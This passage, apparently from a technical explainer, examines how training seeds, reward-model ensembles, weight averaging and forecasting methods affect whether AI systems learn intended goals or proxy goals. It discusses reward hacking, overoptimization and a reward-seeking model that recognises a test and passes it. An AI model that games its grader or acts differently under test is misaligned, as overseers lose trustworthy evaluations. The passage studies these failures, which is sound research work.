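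The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. It is too pessimistic for very small n, so the table also gives the exact value.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Five successes in a row are therefore compatible with a procedure that fails almost half the time. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of seeds fail, a developer needs about 300 runs with no failures, or about 470 with one failure. Training 300 runs would take about 200 GPU-hours for the simplified maze agents and about 12,000 for the original ones.

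The runs must be separate training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same rule to 1,000 samples of reasoning from a model they hadn't yet fine-tuned. None was in Greek, so the true rate for that model was probably below 0.3%. But we can't tell from a thousand good answers by one model what another seed would have produced. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to be safe and helpful, sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from already trained models, because its researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model from several seeds. They acknowledge that this measures only the randomness in generating answers.

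Even 300 successful runs are evidence only about the failures the test can detect. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the test levels, every agent that runs right will pass.

### What voting can add

Developers can also use several models together as a *seed ensemble*. Suppose five agents vote on every move, and each independently has a probability p of pursuing the intended goal instead of a single proxy. The probability that at least three of them pursue the intended goal is

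$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2.$$

| Probability for one model | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 | Above 0.9999 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.154 |

Voting makes the more common goal win more often. An ensemble can therefore turn a modest advantage for the intended goal into a reliable one if most seeds already lead to that goal, but adding members makes the outcome worse if most lead to the proxy.

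When there are several proxies, the intended goal may need less than half of the votes. If 40% of seeds learn the intended goal and 20% learn each of three proxies, a large ensemble will usually follow the intended goal, provided the proxies lead to different actions. If the proxies all lead to the same action, that action wins with 60% of the votes.

A vote among agents can decide a move in a maze, but voting is harder with language models because five of them will rarely write the same answer. Reward models are easier to combine because their output is a number.

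### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. *Overoptimization* occurs when a language model's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. The researchers used a much larger reward model in place of human judges, both to measure true quality and to supply the preferences for training the five smaller models.

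They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R₅. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

Suppose that four reward models give an answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9, while all five give a second answer 2 points. The first answer wins on the mean, 2.6 to 2, but the second wins on the lowest score, 2 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces the first answer's score to about −2.5, so the second wins again.

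When the researchers used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved final quality by about 30% over an average single reward model. When they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs at random, the improvement reached as much as 75%. With this noise, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

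Random labelling errors are a favourable case for ensembles because they don't consistently reward any one feature. But real raters often share a preference for features such as length. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real preference data and got less encouraging results.

They also varied the seed in both pre-training and fine-tuning. At each of three model sizes, they pre-trained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one into five reward models, making 25 for every task. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed on new answers, especially if they came from different pre-training runs. When two such models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

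Ensembles whose members differed in pre-training also worked better than those whose members shared it. On a summarization task, the researchers used the largest reward models to select answers and measured how often the selected answers beat the original language model's. The win rate was 85.3% on average for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble of five with the same pre-training and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pre-training.

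But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of an ensemble shared. Training for helpfulness increased the share of answers in list format to about 50%. Training for better summaries doubled their length and made them copy more of the source. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The ensembles did not prevent any of this, even when their members had different pre-training.

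The lists are particularly worrying for anyone trying to measure a margin from the preference data, because list format didn't predict preferences there. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the language model produced answers far from their training data. Disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning on answers similar to the training data, but much less useful on unfamiliar ones.

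Majority voting helps much less when models share errors. Suppose each of five models fails 10% of the time, half of these failures affect all five at once, and the rest are independent. A majority vote then fails about 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% if all failures were independent. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by having the reward models share a network, each with its own final layer, and uses the lowest of their scores. However, reward models that share most of a network are also likely to share its errors.

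Another method averages the weights of several models to produce a single one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, using different data orders and slightly different settings. Averaging works only when the models share their pre-training. Otherwise, corresponding weights may have unrelated functions, and averaging them can ruin the model.

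Averaging weights also suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging the models' scores does. Suppose a network has two layers, where the first extracts features and the second sets how much each one counts. If a share p of runs learns a feature, averaging the first layer leaves the feature at a fraction p of its full strength. Averaging the second layer multiplies its influence by p again, so its total influence is proportional to p², compared with p when averaging scores.

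| Share of runs that learn each feature | Ratio when averaging scores | Ratio when averaging weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intended 0.9, proxy 0.3 | 3 to 1 in favour of intended | 9 to 1 in favour of intended |
| Intended 0.6, proxy 0.9 | 1.5 to 1 in favour of proxy | 2.25 to 1 in favour of proxy |

Like voting, weight averaging strengthens whatever most runs have in common, so it helps against errors specific to one run, such as memorized labelling errors. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. But if nearly every run learns to reward length, weight averaging will keep that preference.

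In reinforcement learning on a summarization task, a language model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an AI judge. Averaging more reward models delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six didn't improve the best result, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate.

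Different pre-training gives an ensemble more variety, as *Helping or Herding?* found, but the weight averaging in *WARM* requires shared pre-training. Developers who can run only one model at inference time therefore have to give up some of the variety that makes an ensemble effective.

### Forcing the members to differ

If every seed leads to the same proxy, training more copies won't help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, a method that makes a network learn different solutions to the same task. The network has two or more outputs, called heads, which must all label the training data correctly but must disagree on a second, unlabelled set of examples.

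Lee and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognize the animal and the other the background. Both classify every training photograph correctly, but they give different answers for a photograph of a cow in the desert. A person can label that one photograph and keep the head that classified it correctly.

Simply rewarding disagreement could go wrong, because a head that always gives the opposite of another's answer uses exactly the same feature. DivDis instead makes the heads' predictions statistically independent, so that knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other. With the optional safeguard against giving every example the same label left out, the loss is

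$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j),$$

where L is head i's error on the labelled data and I is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when the predictions are independent.

The researchers tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph had a background that matched the bird, so the bird had no margin over the background. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

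| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of two networks | 34.8% |
| The same ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis, keeping the better head | 82.4% |

Choosing between ordinary networks hardly helped, presumably because both relied heavily on the background. DivDis gave the researchers a real alternative. It reduces the number of labels needed by selecting the examples on which the heads disagree most for labeling. Sixteen labels were enough in most of the experiments, and one was enough on the joined images of digits and vehicles.

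The method needs unlabelled examples for which the proxy and the intended feature predict different labels. Its success also varies. On a dataset of celebrity faces, its accuracy on the worst group was only 55%, while another method reached 81% when the researchers tuned it using group labels.

For game-playing agents, the unlabelled examples could be levels with the coin in new places, and designers would need to judge only a few of the agents' choices. This would be much harder with a reward-seeking language model, because someone would have to find situations where pleasing the grader and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour, then judge that behaviour without repeating the grader's mistakes.

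Developers can also use disagreement without keeping an ensemble. Cases on which the heads or seeds disagree are good candidates for cases where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Labelling them correctly and adding them to the training data would increase the intended goal's margin over proxy goals, instead of just helping developers choose among models trained without one.

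### Repeating only part of the training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to repeat experiments like theirs on frontier models. Even academic fine-tuning studies often use one seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets, but trained each of the 104 combinations only once because more runs would have cost too much. Its error bars therefore leave out variation between training runs.

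Repeating only the fine-tuning, from one pre-trained model, takes less compute than repeating pre-training too. A company that will build its product from this model needs to know how often fine-tuning it fails, and can estimate that from the repeated runs. But the estimate may not apply to the next pre-trained model, and the runs will share anything they inherited from pre-training.

Fine-tuning runs may inherit a great deal from the pretrained model they share. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traced cognitive biases mainly to pre-training, and found that changing the fine-tuning seed changed these biases only a little, though slightly more than it changed factual knowledge. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. They similarly found that a model's internal activity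 before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but didn't find a strong run with better alignment and a similar or lower training loss.

If all the fine-tuning runs have the same result, the fine-tuning data may give the intended goal a large margin, or the pre-trained model may bias every run towards the same goal. Developers could distinguish these explanations by pre-training several small models from different seeds, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, and fine-tuning each one several times. The result might not carry over to a larger model, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that the effect of the seed changes with model size.

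### Choosing a model that passes the test

A developer doesn't need every seed to succeed if a test can identify the good ones. Suppose a share s of seeds leads to the intended goal and all of these models pass the test, but a share e of the models with a proxy goal passes too. The probability that a model which passes has the intended goal is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)e}.$$

| Share of seeds with the intended goal | If 10% of proxy models pass | If all proxy models pass |
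|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 71% | 20% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |

In the last row, a developer would need about nine attempts on average to find a model that passes a test which stops 90% of proxy models. That model would still have a 91% chance of pursuing the proxy. Selection works best when training already favours the intended goal, and it doesn't help when the test has no cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Even if the test has such cases, a reward-seeking model that recognizes the test can pass it, which puts the developer in the right-hand column.

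A good score can also fail to predict later behaviour. In one of Ramé and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the highest accuracy on new data selected worse answers than the one ranked second. Developers who choose among many seeds therefore need a second set of disagreement cases that they did not use to choose. They also need to count the seeds they rejected, because a success after nine attempts is much weaker evidence than a success on the first.

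## Can the required margin be predicted before training?

Training many seeds and discarding the failures is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand how many will succeed. A useful forecast would use the data, the starting model and the training method to estimate the share of seeds that will adopt the intended goal. Repeating the forecast for different disagreement shares would produce a curve, and the required margin is the point where that curve reaches the developer's target, such as 99% of seeds.

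The theory covered so far provides only parts of such a prediction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem identifies disagreement shares that are too small to rule out a proxy goal, but it doesn't predict how many seeds will learn the proxy. The formulas for simple classifiers give a required margin, but they depend on signal strengths and starting values that nobody knows how to measure in a language model. Recent work on reinforcement learning starts from how often a model already behaves in a certain way, which is easier to measure.

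### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation of a population to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies it to language models, with the model's possible outputs as the population. Each output has a trait score s, which might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average score, and ω is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step. If each output keeps the same score, then

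$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance is positive when training tends to make outputs with the trait more likely and negative when it tends to make them less likely.

Suppose 30% of outputs have the trait and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely. The trait's share rises to 0.3 × 1.1 = 33%. The covariance of ω and s gives the same increase of 3 percentage points. The average of ω × s is 0.33, the average of ω is always 1, and the average of s is 0.30, so the covariance is 0.33 − 1 × 0.30 = 0.03.

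The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. In a simulation with 8,192 possible pairs of prompts and answers, the researchers gave each pair a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among good answers, and declined when it was more common among bad ones. The researchers call this *hitchhiking*.

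They then tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The researchers varied how often the hint was correct and rewarded only correct answers. They trained three seeds per condition for 100 updates each. To measure dependence on hints, they showed each model 512 questions with a wrong hint, then swapped in a different wrong hint and checked whether the answers followed it.

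In this experiment, the intended goal is to work out the answer and the proxy is to follow the hint. If the model calculates correctly, the intended goal's margin is 1 minus the accuracy of the hints.

| Hints correct in training | Intended goal's margin | Seeds that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2 of 3 |
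| 90% | 0.10 | 2 of 3 |

A control model trained without hints answered 99% of questions without hints correctly, so the model was capable of learning the arithmetic. Early in training, before the model had learned it, copying a fairly reliable hint probably got more reward than calculating. The training method may then have kept the model copying. For each question, it sampled eight answers and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight answers follow the hint, they all get the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

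The table gives only a rough idea of the required margin because each row has three seeds. A row with two failures is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and a row with no failures is compatible with a rate of up to 63%.

### Why the equation is not a forecast

In the hint experiment, the Price equation closely tracked the change in hint dependence. Averaged over seeds, its final estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. But the researchers could calculate ω only by comparing the model before and after each training step. The equation therefore explains a change that has already happened, and a developer can't use it before training to predict which of three seeds will come to depend on hints.

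To forecast a whole run, a developer would also need a rule for how the covariance changes as the model changes. Measurements before training can at least indicate the direction in which features will change. In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a model with 2 billion parameters while it trained on maths problems. Features that correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. The size and timing of the changes varied between features.

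### Forecasts from prevalence and advantage

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection describes an attempt to forecast which behaviours reinforcement learning would strengthen in Beam, the company's model with about 500 billion parameters. Many of these behaviours were already present after supervised fine-tuning, but their frequency could change greatly afterwards.

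The forecast combines a behaviour's prevalence π, the share of attempts that show it, with its *selective advantage* g. The advantage is the amount by which attempts with the behaviour outscore the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. If L = ln(π/(1 − π)) is the logarithm of the odds, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

The product κη is a single constant for how fast the model learns under the training recipe. The equation is the same as in the earlier example of an agent at a fork, with 2κηg replacing the disagreement share.

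As an invented example, suppose that 2κη is 0.1 per training step and a bad habit appears in 10% of attempts. If the reward function gives the habit a slight advantage, g = 0.5, its prevalence rises to about 31% after 200 steps. If a change to the reward function reverses the advantage to −0.5, prevalence instead falls from 10% to about 5% over the same number of steps. With no advantage, it stays at 10%. The pressure on a behaviour weakens as the behaviour becomes rare, so a penalty that quickly halves a bad habit's prevalence may take a very long time to eliminate it.

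Reflection measured π and g before reinforcement learning, from a few dozen groups of scored attempts. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for the others. A related equation forecasts the reward itself:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the equation predicts no improvement.

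Across 318 training runs, the reward forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in each component of the reward, which means they explained about 62% of the variation. A simpler forecast, based on the best reward the starting model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 and explained about 21%.

The 0.79 applies to gains in reward, which are weak evidence about goals. Reflection also reports that the equation correctly predicted whether each misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced habits such as unnecessary formatting. A grader could detect these habits in ordinary training outputs, but often can't detect a proxy goal that way. The equation also gives only one forecast for each starting model and reward function, but a developer who wants a reliable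 margin needs to know how many seeds will depart from that forecast.

### Why small differences at the start can grow

When two goals earn the same reward, training may still favor the one that starts out more common. In Geodesic's toy model of this rich-get-richer effect, each strategy's weight grows in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its advantage over the average attempt. As long as some attempts still fail, both successful strategies beat the average, and the more common one grows faster because the model tries it more often.

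We can calculate the strength of the effect from the model's equations. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed at the start, some by pursuing the intended goal and the rest by pursuing a proxy that earns exactly the same reward.

| Intended and proxy shares of successful attempts at the start | The same shares once 99% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 59% and 41% |
| 60% and 40% | 92% and 8% |
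| 80% and 20% | 99% and 1% |

If only 1% of attempts succeed at the start, a 60/40 split between two strategies becomes 97/3. Training amplifies the initial difference more when the task is harder for the starting model, because the more common strategy's lead has more time to grow.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that if two strategies both earn the highest reward and one starts out more common, its ratio to the other keeps growing. The paper also proves that strategies with lower rewards eventually disappear. A starting point that favors the intended goal can therefore decide the outcome when the margin is zero, but it only delays the proxy goal's takeover when the margin is negative.

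Geodesic illustrates the delay with a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while a hack works every time. If the two are equally common at the start, the model learns the hack. If the hack is rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first, but with more training it switches to the hack, which still earns more reward. A developer who checked the model before the switch would wrongly conclude that the starting point had solved the problem.

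These calculations use the average update. Real training estimates each update from a limited sample of attempts, so it can also amplify luck in the first few steps. Geodesic ran many simulations in which two equally rewarded strategies began equally common, and the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread. In the hacking example, some starting points that were safe on average still led to the hack in some runs.

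The reward may not show this. In another version of the toy model, an aligned and a misaligned motive led to the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Changing their starting shares had no effect on the training curve, but it determined how the model behaved afterwards.

### Forecasting the share of successful runs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) come closest to giving designers the forecast they need, in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built a text game in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The usual tool, here a key, works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. When the key fails, the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. If locks rarely change, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch.

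The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, which let them control how often the models had seen a player switch in time. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a group of attempts at each problem. When switching was rare in the original games, a run almost always learned to switch either for all nine tested obstacles or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine, 138 for none, and 19 for some.

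They could forecast the share of successful runs from a single number, the *expected number of successful groups*. A group counts as successful if at least one of its attempts switches tools at the right moment and wins. If q is the starting model's chance of doing this in one attempt at a given problem, a group of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number, D. The share of runs that learn to switch is then approximately

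$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{\,-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D}\right).$$

The two constants come from a fit to 400 runs. The chance of learning to switch is 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. On the same curve, a 99% chance would take about 125.

The number of groups predicted the outcome better than the number of individual attempts. With the total fixed at 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 when they came in groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste attempts on the easier problems.

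The count also explained some apparent failures. When the original games showed the right switch in only 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it. After the researchers increased the training budget by factors of four and eight, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The curve gives 15.1 runs, although it was apparently fitted to data that included these runs.

The same reasoning can turn a disagreement share into a forecast. Let M be the total number of groups in training, and let h be the probability that a group working on a disagreement case includes at least one attempt that does what the designers intended and earns the reward. Then

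$$D = \alpha M h.$$

Suppose a run has 50,000 groups and h is 2%. If the curve from the text game applied, a 50% chance of learning the intended behaviour would require a disagreement share of 3.5%, and a 99% chance would require 12.5%. Disagreement cases that the agent narrowly fails have a higher h, so fewer of them are needed. This may be why near misses had such a large effect on the maze agents.

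But the text game differs from the problem of proxy goals because its models had to learn a rare skill and the researchers could recognize success from a single action. A single action can't show that a model has learned the intended goal, because a model can take the intended action in every disagreement case and still be pursuing another proxy that fits those cases.

### What the forecasts leave out

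The availability of a goal is still hard to measure before training. Prevalence captures part of it, because a model that often shows a behaviour can produce it easily. But two models can start out equal and learn at different speeds. When Reflection made the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples more concise, the model's starting score for conversation didn't change, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that starting scores can also be misleading, because fine-tuning for more passes over the same data sometimes raised a model's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score. Measuring availability therefore requires combining prevalence with something like the learnability in *Physics of RL*.

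Forecasts also have to account for transfer, because the aim is to predict behaviour in situations that training didn't include. In an extreme example, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters, with equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, accuracy on them rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on those labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The result was the same across five seeds.

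The researchers could predict this because they had planted both characters and knew how each would behave under either label. Developers of ordinary models have no list of characters and how each would behave. Even measuring a tendency in the starting model may be of little help in predicting behavior in distant situations after a long training run, since additional reinforcement learning outweighed the effect of OpenAI's alignment documents in such situations.

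A more basic obstacle is that neither the Price equation nor Reflection's formula can forecast a proxy that nobody has thought to measure. The Price equation needs a trait score, and Reflection's formula needs a grader that can recognize the behaviour. In the hint experiment, the researchers knew in advance which proxy to test for.

Finally, most of the forecasts are for the average across runs, which may not match any single run. For example, if half the seeds in the text game always switch and half never do, the average switch rate is 50%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues forecast the share of successful runs but couldn't predict which ones would succeed. Geodesic lists the spread of outcomes across runs of language models as an open question, and asks whether developers could detect a bad run from its first few steps and restart it. Zhong's 60 runs show how wide that spread can be when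 the reward differs little between outcomes.

### Measuring the curve with pilot runs

Until theory can fill these gaps, developers can measure the success curve on a smaller system. They first need a definition of success, for example taking the intended action in at least 95% of disagreement cases that were not in the training data. They then train several seeds at each of several disagreement shares, keeping everything else the same. Here are invented results for 100 runs:

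| Disagreement share | Seeds that learned the intended goal |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 20 |
| 1% | 4 of 20 |
| 2% | 10 of 20 |
| 4% | 16 of 20 |
| 8% | 19 of 20 |

A common choice for data like these is a logistic curve, in which each doubling of the disagreement share adds a fixed amount to the log odds of success. The best fit is

$$P(\alpha) = \sigma\big(1.43\,\log_2(\alpha/0.02)\big).$$

This curve reaches 90% at a disagreement share of about 5.8% and 99% at about 18%. The type of curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used also fits the data reasonably well, but it reaches 90% at about 5.7% and 99% at only about 10%. A hundred runs are therefore enough to estimate the disagreement share at which nine seeds in ten succeed, but the estimate for 99 in 100 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of curve.

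A developer who needs 99% should therefore use the curve only to choose a share, then test that share by training with new seeds. By the 3/n rule, the test requires about 300 runs without a failure. The seeds have to be new because a share chosen for its good results in the pilot may have done well partly by luck.

The pilot runs should also be as long as the real one, relative to the task. Many of Elliott and colleagues' agents learned to seek the cheese only after a corner-seeking stage, so stopping a pilot during that stage would have made the required margin look much too large. Stopping early can also make the margin look too small, because a proxy that earns slightly more reward may replace the intended goal only after the intended goal has been learned, as in Geodesic's hacking example.

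Developers should also check a sample of the rewards by hand, and include the real grader in the pilot if they can. A pilot with a perfect grader may give a reassuring curve for a system whose real margin is negative.

### From small models to large ones

A developer who can do hundreds of small runs may be able to do only one large one, so the curve from the small pilot runs has to hold for a different model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested something close to this by repeating their experiments under 13 combinations of model size and training settings, 910 runs in total. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor in all of them, but the number a run needed changed. Lowering the learning rate or using a simpler optimizer raised it by a factor of two to three.

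They then fitted a single formula to all but one of the combinations and used it to predict the one left out. The predictions were accurate when the missing combination lay between others in the fit. They failed for lower learning rates and for new model sizes, even though the models had only 1.3 million to 85 million parameters and size had no detectable effect on the number of groups needed. Predictions for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would require extrapolating much further.

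Larger models may also learn different proxies. A small model that can't work out what its grader rewards can't be a successful reward-seeker, so training runs with such models would not show how large a margin the intended goal needs over reward-seeking. As a model becomes more capable, a proxy that was too complex for it may become easy to learn.

Developers can reduce some of this uncertainty by expressing the pilot's curve in terms of expected successful groups instead of the disagreement share. They can estimate this count for the large model before training it, by sampling its attempts at the planned disagreement cases. The estimate would reflect whether the large model already takes the intended action more often than a small one. If the action is very rare, however, sampling requires many attempts. A developer would need about a million attempts to see ten successes at a rate of one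 in 100,000. Sampling also requires a model that can do the whole task. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat their experiment with Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid replies.

Before relying on a curve, developers can test whether it extrapolates across small pilot models. For example, they could fit the curve to pilots of two sizes and write down a prediction for a third, larger pilot before training it. If the prediction fails, they have no reason to trust the curve for a model 100 times larger. If it succeeds, they have some evidence that the curve will hold at the next size up, provided that the larger model doesn't learn a proxy that none of the smaller ones could.
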